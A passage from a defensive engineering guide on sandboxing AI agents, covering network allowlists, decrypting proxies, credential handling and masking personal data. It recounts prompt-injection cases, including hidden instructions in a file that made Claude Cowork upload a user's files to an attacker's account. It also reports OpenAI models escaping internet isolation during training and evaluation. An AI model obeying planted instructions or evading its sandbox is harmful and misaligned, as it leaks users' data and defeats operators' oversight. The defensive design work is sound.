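|---|---|---|
| `example.com` | yes | no |
| `*.example.com` | no | yes |
| `**.example.com` | yes | yes |

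A deny rule in Codex overrides any allow rule. Wildcard symbols can mean different things in different products. In *Handle outbound traffic*, Cloudflare's guide to containers on its cloud platform, `*` stands for any sequence of characters. The pattern `*example.com` would therefore also match `notexample.com`, which someone else might own.

An allowed hostname can still lead somewhere unexpected, because the domain's owner chooses which numeric address it points to. Codex looks up the name before connecting and refuses to connect if the lookup fails or times out, or if the address belongs to the local machine or a private network. Without this check, an allowed name might lead to the shop's order database, which outsiders cannot reach directly. OpenAI calls the check best-effort because the connection may not use the address that Codex checked. Where hostile name servers are a concern,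 OpenAI recommends adding a control at a lower layer.

### Name lookups and logs

Programs look up addresses through the Domain Name System (DNS). A lookup is outgoing traffic, so a sandbox that blocks every connection but answers every lookup can still let data out. The socket design can avoid this by having programs inside the container pass the hostname to the proxy, which looks it up only after checking the allowlist.

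If programs in the sandbox need DNS, the limit should cover both the server that answers and the names the programs can look up. When a developer turns off general internet access on Cloudflare's containers, lookups go only to Cloudflare's own servers, but the names are not restricted. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in DNS filtering, according to OpenAI's report as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI says it has since added blocks at two independent layers and restricted lookups to a limited list.

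The proxy should log every decision, with the session, the hostname and the rule that applied. OpenAI exports its proxy's allow and deny events together with user prompts and tool results. If security software flags an odd connection, investigators can look up what the user had asked for. OpenAI also uses these logs to see how often the sandbox blocks or prompts, and where its settings need adjusting.

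### What a proxy can read of an encrypted request

Most web traffic uses HTTPS, which encrypts a request between the program and the server. What a proxy can check depends on whether it decrypts the request first. Suppose a program asks the shop's mail provider to send an email:

| Part of the request | Proxy that does not decrypt | Proxy that decrypts |
|---|---|---|
| Hostname, `api.mail.example` | as the program gives it | yes |
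| Time and amount of data | yes | yes |
| Action and path, `POST /v1/send` | no | yes |
| Account key | no | yes |
| Recipient and text | no | yes |

Claude Code's built-in proxy relies on the hostname that the program supplies and does not decrypt traffic. Anthropic warns that this may let some traffic reach hosts outside the allowlist. For stronger guarantees, it recommends connecting a proxy that decrypts traffic.

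A decrypting proxy sits between two encrypted connections:

1. The program connects to the proxy, which presents a certificate for `api.mail.example`.
2. The proxy decrypts the request and checks it. It can then refuse the request, change it or leave it as it is.
3. If the request passes, the proxy encrypts it again and sends it to the real server.

A program would normally reject the certificate in step 1, because it accepts only certificates signed by an authority it trusts. The operator therefore creates a certificate authority and adds it to the sandbox's trusted list. Anyone who obtained that authority's private key could impersonate any website to the programs in the sandbox. Cloudflare (2026) reduces this danger by creating a separate authority for each sandbox and keeping the private key outside it.

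Decryption causes some practical problems. Programs that keep their own list of trusted certificate authorities need extra configuration. Others accept only one particular certificate, so the operator has to exempt them, and the proxy cannot read their traffic. The proxy also handles every password and customer record in the traffic it decrypts in readable form, which makes it a valuable target for attackers.

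Developers can also easily assume that decryption is on when it is not. On Cloudflare's ordinary containers, rules written in code do not apply to HTTPS requests until the developer turns on interception. Until then, a rule that blocks uploads would stop an unencrypted upload but not an encrypted one to an allowed host. The developer can fix this by turning on interception and making the container trust the certificate authority.

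### What three products allow at the start

Codex, Claude Code and GitLab's agent platform all start with a short or empty list of destinations that an agent can reach. They differ more in how the list grows. The information on GitLab comes from its *Remote execution environment sandbox*, which covers agents that run on a server rather than on a developer's machine.

| | Codex on the user's machine | Claude Code with its sandbox on | GitLab |
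|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed at the start | nothing | nothing | the local machine, the GitLab site and its agent service |
| A command needs another destination | asks for approval | asks for approval | refuses |
| Easiest way to widen access | turn on the network | approve a prompt | add domains to the project's file |
| Administrator's control | managed network policy | only the managed list counts | strict mode |

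In Codex, one setting turns on network access for commands and another turns on the proxy that restricts it. If a user turns on only the first, every command has unrestricted outbound access. Someone who wanted to install a single package could easily make this mistake. With both settings on, the list of allowed destinations starts empty and the user adds what the task needs.

Codex also has a newer system of permission profiles, still in beta, that keeps the network off by default. OpenAI's *Permissions* is unclear about what happens when a profile turns the network on without naming any domains. Its text mentions "full network behavior by default," but its list of settings says Codex blocks domain requests if there are no allow entries. The first statement may apply when the proxy isn't running. It is safest to write domain rules in every profile that uses the network.

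Codex's cloud version divides each job into two phases. The setup phase can use the network to install software and has access to any secrets the user has configured. Codex removes those secrets before the second phase, when the agent works offline unless the user has enabled internet access.

Claude Code prompts the user the first time a command needs a new domain. Approving the prompt adds the domain to the allowed list, so a hasty approval can also give later commands access. An administrator can instead make Claude Code automatically refuse every domain that is not on the organization's own list. Even then, developers can name commands that run outside the sandbox, and no setting lets the administrator lock the list of those commands.

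These limits do not cover everything the agent does. Claude Code's web-fetching tool follows separate domain rules. Codex's profiles do not apply to tool servers or app connectors. Codex's web search is also separate. By default, it returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages.

OpenAI's managed policy for its own staff allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for the rest. Its published example blocks pastebin.com, a site where anyone can post text.

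### How GitLab combines two lists

A GitLab administrator can set a list for the whole organization, and each project can have its own list in `agent-config.yml`. In *flexible mode*, GitLab merges the two lists. In *strict mode*, a project can tighten the limits but not loosen them.

Suppose the administrator allows `packages.shop.example` and leaves GitLab's optional list of recommended domains off. A project's settings then have these effects:

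| Setting in the project's file | Flexible mode | Strict mode |
|---|---|---|
| Allow `files.example` | GitLab adds it to the allowlist | GitLab ignores it |
| Deny `tracker.example` | GitLab adds it to the denylist | GitLab adds it to the denylist |
| Turn on the recommended domains | they become reachable | they stay off |
| Allow all Unix sockets, which the administrator has not allowed | all sockets open | no change |

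Strict mode suits an organization where a small team decides what agents may reach. Flexible mode saves that team from handling every request, but it makes the project's file a security setting. GitLab's sandbox lets the agent write to its working directory, which may include this file, so someone should review any change to it before it takes effect. Codex and Claude Code instead make their own settings read-only inside the sandbox.

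GitLab's default domains stay on the list in both modes. All of these limits apply only while the sandbox is running, and by default GitLab and Claude Code continue without it if it cannot start.

### About 170 recommended domains

Coding agents often need to download packages, and listing every download site takes time. GitLab therefore offers a ready-made list of about 170 entries, which a project or an administrator can turn on with one setting. The list is off by default, and GitLab warns that someone could use these destinations to take data out.

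Many entries are ordinary package sites for languages such as Python and Rust. Others do much more than supply packages:

- `storage.googleapis.com` and `*.s3.amazonaws.com` are general file storage from Google and Amazon. Any customer of these companies can keep files there.
- `gist.github.com` is a site for sharing text, much like the one that OpenAI blocks for its own staff.
- `compute.googleapis.com` manages rented machines in Google's cloud.

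Storage services are probably on the list because many projects keep their downloads there. But an allowlist cannot distinguish downloads from uploads by hostname. The wildcard for Amazon's storage also covers all of Amazon's storage customers, so an agent that needs one file from a software project can also reach storage rented by an attacker.

A team can avoid most of this by finding out which hosts an installation uses and allowing only those. It can also open the network while the sandbox installs its packages, then close it before the rest of the work, as Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) suggests. A team that keeps adding packages throughout the day will find this awkward, and may do better with a company package server that offers only approved packages and accepts no uploads from agents.

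### Adding credentials outside the sandbox

Many destinations require a key. The simplest method is to put the key inside the sandbox, but then the agent can read it and might leak it. Cloudflare also considers short-lived tokens, which an agent obtains by proving its identity. These limit the damage from a leak, but many services do not accept them.

In Cloudflare's recommended design, the sandbox never contains the key. A program in the sandbox sends its request without it. An *outbound handler*, a small piece of trusted code that runs outside the sandbox on the same machine, then adds the key and forwards the request.

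Suppose the shop runs the program that sends its emails in one of Cloudflare's containers. With interception on and the mail provider on the allowlist, its handler could be:

```
ShopMailer.outboundByHost = {
  "api.mail.example": (request, env) => {
    const path = new URL(request.url).pathname;
    if (request.method !== "POST" || path !== "/v1/send") {
      return new Response("Not allowed", { status: 403 });
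    }
    const outgoing = new Request(request);
    outgoing.headers.set("Authorization", `Bearer ${env.MAIL_KEY}`);
    return fetch(outgoing);
  },
};
```

The first half refuses everything except sending an email. The second half adds the key, replacing any other key in the same header. The shop can change the key in the handler's environment without changing anything inside the container. The handler can also look up a different key for each container, so the shop could withdraw one container's access without affecting the others.

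The handler checks each request before adding the key because hiding the key from the agent doesn't stop the agent from using it. If the handler added the key to every request, a manipulated program could still read old emails or change the account's settings.

Anthropic applies the same idea to Git, which programmers use to store and share versions of their code. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, the sandbox holds a credential that works only with a special proxy. The proxy checks this credential and the action the agent is attempting, such as whether it is sending code to the permitted branch. If these checks pass, the proxy attaches the token that GitHub accepts.

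Credentials can also enter a sandbox unnoticed. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox inherit the environment variables of the program that started them, including any keys stored there. They can also read most files on the computer, including the file where Amazon's cloud tools store keys. Anthropic provides settings, off by default, that remove its own and cloud providers' credentials from the environment and block access to chosen files.

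### When the user pastes in the attack

In Anthropic's internal exercise, described at the start, an employee pasted in a prompt that led Claude Code to send out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Whether a network limit would have stopped this depends on the type of limit.

With its default settings, Claude Code's sandbox would have let the command read the credentials, then required the user to approve the new domain. A user who had just been persuaded to run the prompt might well have approved it. A managed allowlist would have blocked the domain without offering that choice, and a rule against reading the credentials file would have stopped the command earlier.

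### Files that left through an approved domain

A limit on network destinations must still allow those the product needs, and allowing one of these was enough to cause a leak from Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine and restricts its network traffic with an allowlist. The list included Anthropic's API, the service through which programs use Claude, because Cowork cannot work without it.

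Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside report. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the list.

Nothing checked whose account the request used. Anthropic added a proxy that decrypts traffic to its API and accepts only requests with the session token issued to that virtual machine, so a key to any other account no longer works. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere.

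Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from one by any other customer's program. The choice is reasonable, but it gives up some of the separation an outside proxy provides, because a program that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to interfere with a check running there.

A log would have been little help in finding the leak. Anthropic notes more generally that when a manipulated agent sends data out through a permitted service, the log records only a successful, authorized call.

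Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant" because it gives the agent every function it can reach at that domain. Cowork's allowlist included the API so that Cowork could get Claude's answers, but the same entry also allowed file uploads to any account. A more precise entry would name the permitted function and account as well as the host, and enforcing it requires a proxy that can read the request.

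Allowing a service also exposes it to whatever the agent tries. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI models under evaluation in July 2026 circumvented the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* draws the lesson that an allowed service becomes part of what an agent can attack. The company package server suggested earlier therefore needs prompt security updates, its own access checks and its own network limit.

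### Writing the refund agent's allowlist

The shop can now write the list for the machine that runs its harness. For each entry, someone should ask what the agent could do there:

- **Store:** can it leave data where someone outside the shop could read it?
- **Forward:** can the service pass a message, a file or money to someone else?
- **Fetch:** can it bring in content that a stranger wrote, or make the service retrieve something on its behalf?

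A developer's first draft might contain every host that anyone has mentioned:

| Draft entry and its purpose | Store | Forward | Fetch | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `*.shop.example`, for the tool gateway | anything the shop's sites accept | depends on the site | internal pages | replace with `gateway.shop.example` |
| `api.model.example`, for the language model | conversations and uploaded files | depends on the provider's tools | web pages, if the provider offers this | keep, for one function and one account |
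| `api.pay.example`, for refunds | payment records | money | payment details | move to the refund server's list |
| `api.mail.example`, for emails | sent messages | any text to any address | replies from strangers | move to the mail server's list |
| `*.s3.amazonaws.com`, for photos of damaged goods | files in anyone's storage | links to those files | files from anyone's storage | remove |
| `registry.npmjs.org`, for JavaScript packages | published packages | packages to anyone who installs them | code from strangers | remove |
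| `errors.example`, for crash reports | order data in error messages | alerts to staff | nothing | remove |

This list can omit the payment company and the mail provider because only the tool servers contact them. Each server should have its own list with one outside destination. Then, if someone takes over the mail server, its network limit will keep it from reaching the payment company.

The other removals require small changes. The order-lookup tool can return a customer's photo, so the harness never needs direct access to storage. The shop can install packages when it builds the harness's container and block the package site afterward. The harness can write crash reports to a local log, and a separate program can remove customer data from them before sending them out.

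Two entries remain:

| Entry | Conditions |
|---|---|
| `gateway.shop.example` | the gateway checks every tool call, as before |
| `api.model.example` | only requests for a model's answer, with the shop's own key, which the proxy adds |

The proxy needs to decrypt traffic to the model provider, for the same reason as in the Cowork case, but not traffic to the gateway, which reads the full request anyway. The proxy should refuse file uploads and replace any key in the request with the shop's own. If the provider can fetch web pages as part of an answer, the shop should switch off that feature for its account or have the proxy refuse requests that use it.

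If the shop keeps the shell for weekly totals, it should run the shell in a separate sandbox with no network access. Adding up refunds requires only the exported files and a program to read them. If the shell shared the harness's sandbox, its commands could also reach the model provider.

The list will need pruning again as the business changes. This is easier if each entry has a recorded owner and reason, and the proxy's log shows which entries nobody has used for a month. When a provider announces a new feature, the owner should repeat the three questions, because the feature may become available at a host the shop already allows. When the log shows a refused request, someone should find out what caused it before adding its destination to the list. The cause could be a tool that someone forgot to list or an instruction in a delivery note.

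## Detecting and masking personal data in requests

The refund agent's harness can now reach only the gateway and the model provider, but both routinely receive customers' details. Each request to the model provider includes the conversation and any order records the agent has looked up. A network limit allows that request even if it contains a card number, so the shop also needs a filter that finds and removes personal data in the text before the request is sent.

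### Five places where personal data crosses

A single refund gives personal data five chances to reach someone who doesn't need it:

| Crossing | Example | Who receives it | Where a filter can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | she types her card number into the chat | model provider | harness, before the model call |
| Tool result | the order record includes her home address | model provider | gateway or harness, before the result joins the model's input |
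| Tool arguments | the text of an email quotes the address | tool server and the email's recipient | gateway, before the call |
| Final answer | the reply includes another customer's details | the person in the chat | harness, before display |
| Logs and traces | copies of all of the above | staff and any logging company | before anything writes the log |

*Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) recommends placing a filter before the model call so that the model provider, the logs and the *traces* (stored records of each step, used for debugging) all receive the same masked text. This works only if the harness doesn't log the raw message before the filter runs.

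Filtering only the final answer is a poor substitute for masking personal data before the model reads it. *Where Privacy Risk Lives in English-Source Multilingual RAG* (2026) reports tests of a system that answers questions from English documents and runs a pattern filter on its answers. When the questions were in English, the system leaked the targeted name or address for 35 of 40 documents in at least one of three attempts. The filter's patterns covered emails, phone numbers and nine-digit numbers, so they could not catch names, and nothing removed the names from the documents before the model read them.

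Old messages are also easy to miss. A harness normally sends the whole conversation again at every turn, so a filter that cleaned only the newest message would send the customer's details again with her next question. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes a filter that keeps two histories, one with the real values for the user and one with replacements for the model.

Products differ in which crossings they cover. Presidio and Privacy Filter, two detectors explained below, scan only the text that a developer passes to them, so either could cover all five crossings or just one. SurrogateShield covers messages to the model and restores the real values in the model's replies.

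A model returns a tool call as structured data, separate from its written reply, so a filter can scan every reply and still miss an address in a tool call. The shop should use an invented card number to test whether Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's filter for model inputs and outputs, scans tool arguments. Until a test shows that it does, the shop should assume that it doesn't and put its own filter at the gateway.

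### Patterns and checksums

The simplest detector is a *regular expression* (regex), a pattern that describes the format of a value. For a US Social Security number, the pattern is three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and four digits.

Shape alone produces many false alarms, since a 16-digit tracking number looks just like a card number. Card numbers include a check digit that helps to tell them apart. The test, called the Luhn checksum, works like this for the number 4111 1111 1111 1111:

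1. Starting from the right, double every second digit, and subtract 9 from any result above 9. Here the 4 becomes 8, and seven of the 1s become 2s.
2. Add up all the digits, doubled or not: 8 + 14 + 8 = 30.
3. Accept the number if the total is divisible by 10.

SurrogateShield tests possible card numbers with a checksum. About one random number in ten passes, so the test removes roughly 90% of false alarms from tracking numbers. SurrogateShield uses a similar checksum for US bank routing numbers.

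The checksum also makes the filter miss mistyped card numbers. If a customer gets one digit wrong, the test fails and the filter lets the other 15 correct digits through. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, therefore flag any value that the text presents as a card number, whether or not it passes the checksum. The shop can combine the two approaches by masking a 16-digit number if it passes the test or if a word such as "card" appears nearby.

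Some identifiers have no checksum and almost no distinctive format. Microsoft notes that a driver's license number could be any nine-digit number. SurrogateShield flags a license number only if a phrase such as "driver's license" appears within 60 characters of it.

### Recognizing names

Names have no fixed format. But the shop knows the logged-in customer's name, so a filter can search for it. Yashwant and colleagues call this a *known-entity rule*. It would miss the name of the neighbor who took in the parcel.

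Finding unfamiliar names requires *named-entity recognition*, in which a trained model uses the surrounding words to label names of people, places and organizations. In "Greta Fontaine signed for it," the capital letters and the position before "signed" both suggest that "Greta Fontaine" is a person's name.

Microsoft's *Presidio* is an open-source toolkit that combines this with patterns, checksums and nearby context words. Hsu and Berlin credit the current version to a project called Data Privacy Stack. Presidio works in three steps:

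1. Several recognizers search the text. Each match has a type, a start, an end and a confidence score.
2. Presidio drops matches whose score is below a threshold that the developer chooses.
3. A separate component replaces the remaining matches.

In Yashwant and colleagues' tests, the name-recognition model tagged the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person and extended some names past a line break into the address below. They fixed these errors with a list of words to ignore and a rule that ends every name at the line break. A shop whose products have people's names, such as a kettle called the Amelia, would need a similar list.

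### Token classifiers

OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a *token classifier*, a model that labels every word or piece of a word in the text. OpenAI released it for free use in April 2026. It is small enough to run on a laptop, so a company can mask its data without first sending it elsewhere.

According to the model card from OpenAI (2026), the model recognizes eight types of data: people, addresses, emails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. For each type, it has four labels, for the beginning, inside and end of an item and for an item that is only one token long. With a label for ordinary text, that makes 8 × 4 + 1 = 33. If each word is one token, a sentence might come out like this:

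| Ana | Ruiz | lives | at | 12 | Mill | Lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| person, begin | person, end | ordinary | ordinary | address, begin | address, inside | address, end |

The model scores every token for all 33 labels in a single pass, using the words on both sides of the token. A second step then picks the best valid sequence of labels. For example, an "inside" label can't follow ordinary text. Developers can adjust this step to mask more text or less.

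The filter detects much more personal data when the surrounding text indicates what the data is. OpenAI tested it on short examples with and without a clue such as "This is my home landline number." The filter found 86.3% of items when the clue came first, 70.5% when it came afterward and 58.4% with no clue. For phone numbers, the share dropped from 91.9% with the clue first to 31.8% without one. Tool arguments are often bare values, so a gateway should pass each argument's name to the filter along with its value. The filter then reads `phone: 442 222 47571` instead of just the digits.

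### Block, mask or replace

Once the filter has found something, the shop has to decide what to do with it. Suppose an order record contains "Ana Ruiz paid from account 20718834":

| Action | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Block | nothing, because the harness stops the request |
| Mask | [REDACTED] paid from account [REDACTED] |
| Consistent placeholder | [PERSON_1] paid from account [ACCOUNT_1] |
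| Realistic substitute | Julia Stein paid from account 53190276 |

Blocking suits data that should never be in the request, such as another customer's card number in an outgoing email. Plain masking lets the request proceed, but the model can no longer tell two people apart. Consistent placeholders solve this by giving each value its own number for the whole conversation.

The numbering depends on how well the software matches names that refer to the same person. Yashwant and colleagues' software gives "Andre Kowalczyk" one placeholder and "Andre" another, so the model could take them for two people. The shop can avoid this for its own customer by linking every part of her name to a single placeholder.

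Realistic substitutes for personal data read more naturally than placeholders. In Jathanna's comparison, substitutes scored 94.85% on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, and placeholders scored 81.59%. When Jathanna asked a language model to work out the original values from 100 altered messages, it recovered none of those replaced with substitutes and 1.53% of those replaced with placeholders.

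Placeholders are still a better choice than realistic substitutes for an agent that takes actions. If a placeholder reaches the payment company by mistake, the refund fails and someone notices. A realistic account number might belong to a stranger, who would then get the refund. Realistic substitutes can also be slow to produce. In *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*, Sadani and Kumar (2026) used a small language model to write them on an ordinary processor, which took 41.2 seconds per document, compared with 1.7 seconds for placeholders.

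None of these actions protects data that the filter misses. Sadani and Kumar tested Privacy Filter with placeholders and with two kinds of substitute, and 24.9% of the personal values remained in the text each time.

### Why the refund tool needs the real account number

The model can work with a placeholder such as [ACCOUNT_1] because it only has to pass the account number from one tool to another, but a payment company needs the real digits to send money.

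The shop's own refund server avoids the problem by looking up the original payment from the order number. But suppose the shop switches to an outside refund service that has no access to its payment records. The gateway can then restore the number for that tool alone:

1. The order lookup returns account 20718834. The gateway stores the number in a private table for this conversation and gives the harness `[ACCOUNT_1]`.
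2. The model writes `issue_refund(order_id="4417", amount=38.00, account="[ACCOUNT_1]")`.
3. The gateway checks the refund permission. It then checks a second rule, which says that this tool may receive an account number in this argument.
4. The gateway inserts the real number and sends the call. Its log keeps the placeholder.
5. If the confirmation repeats the account number, the gateway replaces it with `[ACCOUNT_1]` again.

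If an instruction hidden in a delivery note causes the model to email the account number to a stranger, the email contains "[ACCOUNT_1]" instead of the number, because the mail tool is not permitted to receive account numbers. The shop could let the mail tool restore the customer's name, but only in emails to her own address.

The table should also record where each value came from, as with data-origin labels, so that the gateway refuses an account number that someone typed into the chat. A customer could also type "[ACCOUNT_1]" herself, so the filter should change any text in her message that looks like a placeholder.

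The private table now holds the data the shop wants to protect. SurrogateShield encrypts its table separately for each conversation and never sends it off the user's device. Microsoft's Presidio can instead replace a value with an encrypted version and decrypt it later, so the shop has to protect the encryption key rather than a table.

### What name recognition adds and what it costs

Yashwant and colleagues measured how much accuracy and time a filter costs. They generated 100 short resumes, averaging 523 characters, with 900 personal values to remove and 600 business terms to keep. Their four designs shared the known-entity rule and a set of patterns for addresses and birth dates:

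| Design | Personal values caught | Median time | Time to load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 88.9% | 0.20 ms | under 1 ms |
| Presidio | 100% | 37.59 ms | 5.0 s |
| Presidio for names, patterns for the rest | 100% | 30.23 ms | 1.4 s |
| Presidio's underlying name recognizer, patterns for the rest | 100% | 13.48 ms | 1.7 s |

All four designs kept every business term. The slowest added 37.59 ms per scan, or 0.41% of the median model call time of 9,120 ms. An agent scans text several times per task, but ten scans at that speed would still take less than 0.4 seconds. The loading time matters more for a service that starts a new process for every request.

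Privacy Filter needs more computing power. Hsu and Berlin measured a median of 173.9 ms on a graphics processor, and Sadani and Kumar report about a second per 512 tokens on an ordinary processor. At that speed, scanning a long conversation at every turn would cause a noticeable delay.

A filter's *recall* is the share of values it catches. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 requests with two identifiers each. At 88.9% recall, the filter leaves 20,000 × 0.111 = 2,220 identifiers unmasked.

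The real number could be far higher, because the misses were concentrated in one type of data. In the test, patterns caught every email address, phone number and postal address but missed all 100 names of the applicants' references. Each resume had one such name, so every resume was left with a name unmasked even though recall was 88.9%. If each of the shop's requests contained one email address and one unfamiliar name, patterns alone would leave 10,000 identifiers unmasked.

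### How far the perfect score carries over

The 100% score is weak evidence of how well name recognition works on other text. The known-entity rule finds the applicants' own names, so the model only had to find the references' names, which the generator chose from a list of five. All the resumes also had the same layout.

The researchers also tailored their list of words to ignore to this kind of resume, which helped to keep all 600 business terms. They say the 100% result applies only to this set, and they expect all four designs to miss some values in real text.

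Results on other data support their caution. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran Presidio with the same name recognizer and standard settings on several datasets. Presidio scored 0.431 out of 1 on a general dataset and 0.273 on medical questions. In *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive details, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. Both tests used stricter matching rules and left out the custom patterns, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the 100% result.

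### Three scores for Privacy Filter

Privacy Filter's published scores vary just as widely. The usual score is *F1*, which combines recall with *precision*, the share of flagged items that really are personal data:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

OpenAI reports 94.04% precision and 98.04% recall on PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic dataset in six languages, which gives an F1 of 96%. Sadani and Kumar measured an F1 of 58.7% on 100 synthetic documents, such as tax forms, pay stubs and bank statements. Their reported precision of 61.9% and recall of 62.7% would give an F1 of about 62%, so they may have averaged the scores of individual documents.

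The third score comes from Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *REDACTIONBENCH*, who collected 200 documents, most of them based on real ones, and labeled them by hand. Some items are *mandatory* to mask. Others are *contextual*, which means that masking them is optional. Their *R-Score* is calculated like this:

R-Score = masked share of each mandatory item, added up / (number of mandatory items + penalties)

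A false alarm adds 1 to the penalties, or 2 if it covers the whole gap between two items. A contextual item that the filter masks only partly adds the share left unmasked. Suppose a page has four mandatory items, and the filter masks three completely and half of the fourth. It also masks part of a product name, which is a false alarm. Its R-Score is 3.5 / (4 + 1) = 0.70. If only exact matches counted, precision would be 3/5, recall 3/4 and F1 about 0.67.

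Privacy Filter's average R-Score was 0.58, while the best large language models averaged 0.71. The 0.58 is close to 0.587 only by coincidence, because the two scores measure different things.

The choice of measure explains only a small part of the difference between 96% and 0.587. OpenAI calculated its 96% F1 score over individual tokens, and the score fell to 92.6% when it counted only exact matches of whole items. Differences in the labels and documents seem to explain much more.

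Labels differ because people disagree about what is private. Brynjólfsson and colleagues asked 85 people to mask parts of their documents. The participants masked 89.4% of mandatory items but only 47.7% of contextual ones, and the share of contextual items each person masked ranged from hardly any to nearly all. When Hsu and Berlin scored the same output from their own detector against two sets of labels, its recall on Social Security numbers was 92.3% with one set and 23.7% with the other.

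OpenAI's own tests include a similar case, a dataset of medical and legal questions that labels only the writer's details as personal. The filter therefore loses points for correctly finding anyone else's details. Its F1 score on this dataset was 54.5%, which rose to 96.2% after training on a tenth of the dataset's training examples.

The kind of document also matters. On Sadani and Kumar's forms, dates made up 44.5% of the false alarms. Forms contain many dates that don't identify anyone, such as the end of a pay period. Non-English addresses caused the most misses.

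None of the three scores predicts how well the filter would work on the shop's orders, so the shop needs its own test set of a few hundred messages and order records that staff have labeled according to a written policy. Yashwant and colleagues recommend running such a test before every change to the patterns or the model, and counting both the personal data the filter missed and the useful text it removed.

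### The cost of false alarms

Recall and precision together show how many mistakes of each kind to expect. For the shop's 20,000 identifiers:

| If Privacy Filter did as well as on | Identifiers left unmasked | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k | 392 | about 1,240 |
| Sadani and Kumar's forms | 7,460 | about 7,720 |

The number of false alarms is the number of correct finds multiplied by (1 / precision − 1). The first row is only a rough guide because OpenAI's percentages are calculated from tokens, not whole identifiers.

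The effect of a false alarm depends on whether the shop blocks the request or masks the data. If the shop blocks each flagged request for staff to review, 1,240 false alarms cost $1,240 at the $1 per review assumed earlier. Masking costs less but can stop the agent from working, for example if it hides the order number. In an example from OpenAI's announcement, the filter masks a product launch date and a project file number, neither of which seems to identify a person.

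A restorable placeholder makes most false alarms harmless. If the filter mistakes order number 4417 for an account number and replaces it with [ACCOUNT_2], the agent can still look up the order, as long as the gateway is allowed to restore the number for the lookup tool. The shop should therefore use placeholders by default and block only when it is confident in the detection, such as when a number passes the card checksum and is about to be sent in an email.

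Detectors also have to identify the type of each item correctly if the action depends on the type. In one of Hsu and Berlin's examples, two detectors mistook a German card number for a tax number and a phone number. A shop that blocks card numbers but only logs phone numbers would have let the card number through.

Another way to control false alarms is to set the filter's threshold using ordinary traffic. Hsu and Berlin chose thresholds at which each type of data caused a false alarm in at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. If the shop's traffic were similar, it would get at most 10 false alarms per type in 10,000 requests. At these thresholds, Privacy Filter detected phone numbers in about 95% of the examples containing them in one dataset and 87% in another.

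### Details that identify someone in combination

A filter can remove every name and number and still leave enough to identify the customer. Jathanna cites privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney's estimate that the combination of ZIP code, date of birth and gender is unique for 87% of people in the United States. In the resumes Yashwant and colleagues used, a reference's job title and employer might be enough.

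SurrogateShield looks for ten such combinations. When it finds one, it warns the user and replaces every part of it. This helps with known combinations, but no list can cover a message like "I'm the only vet on the island."

The most reliable remedy is to keep the details out of the conversation. The refund agent needs the item, date and price of the purchase, so the lookup tool can leave out the customer's date of birth and address. If the agent has to check whether the customer is an adult, the tool can return yes or no. For free text, a large language model can look for combinations of details that could identify someone, but it should run on the shop's own machines so that the check doesn't send the data to yet another company.

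### Other languages

Detectors usually do best in English. When a clue preceded each item, Privacy Filter found 95.6% of items in English but 71.5% to 82.1% in the test's 11 other languages, which included Turkish, Arabic and Hindi. Hsu and Berlin's detector works well in more languages, but its recall on several kinds of ID and card numbers was about 65% to 77% in Hindi and Telugu, compared with at least 97% in six European languages.

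Uppala reports far worse results, with F1 scores of 0.04 for Farsi and 0.03 for Ukrainian. These scores probably exaggerate the problem. The test used names from encyclopedia and news text, and Privacy Filter is designed not to mask the names of public figures, so it scored only 0.40 even in English. In OpenAI's own synthetic tests, Privacy Filter scored about 0.88 in Arabic and 0.90 in Russian.

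The best remedy is to train a detector on a few examples in each language. Uppala trained XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual model, on 100 labeled customer-support messages. Its F1 in German was 0.83, against 0.60 for Privacy Filter without extra training, and results were similar in French and Spanish. Uppala didn't try this with non-Latin scripts, so a shop with customers in Ukraine would have to test it. Until then, the shop could hold back free text in any language its filter handles badly and have the agent work from structured fields such as the order number and the type of fault.

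### Streamed answers

Many chat services display an answer while the model is still writing it. A filter that checks each piece separately can miss a card number split across two pieces, and the first half is already on the customer's screen when the second arrives. Later text may also show that an earlier item was personal data, but by then the filter has already released it.

The harness can hold back the text until a sentence is complete, scan it together with the previous sentence and then display it. This adds a short delay but keeps placeholders whole, so the harness can replace "[PERSON_1]" with the customer's name before she sees the reply. For answers that might contain very sensitive data, the shop can turn off streaming and scan the complete reply.

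Masking tool results before they reach the model gives stronger protection than filtering only the answer, because the model can't repeat an account number that it never received. The filter on the answer then only has to catch personal data that the masking missed.

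## When a check cannot start or stops working

The filter that masks tool results can crash, respond too slowly or fail to install, as can the shop's gateway and proxy. Someone needs to decide beforehand whether actions will then proceed unchecked (fail open) or stop (fail closed). Often nobody does, and the product's default applies.

The table gives an example of each common fault, taken from Claude Code, GitLab's remote flows (agents that run as jobs on a server) or Copilot Studio (Microsoft's tool for building company agents).

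| Fault | Example | Fail-open result | Fail-closed result | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
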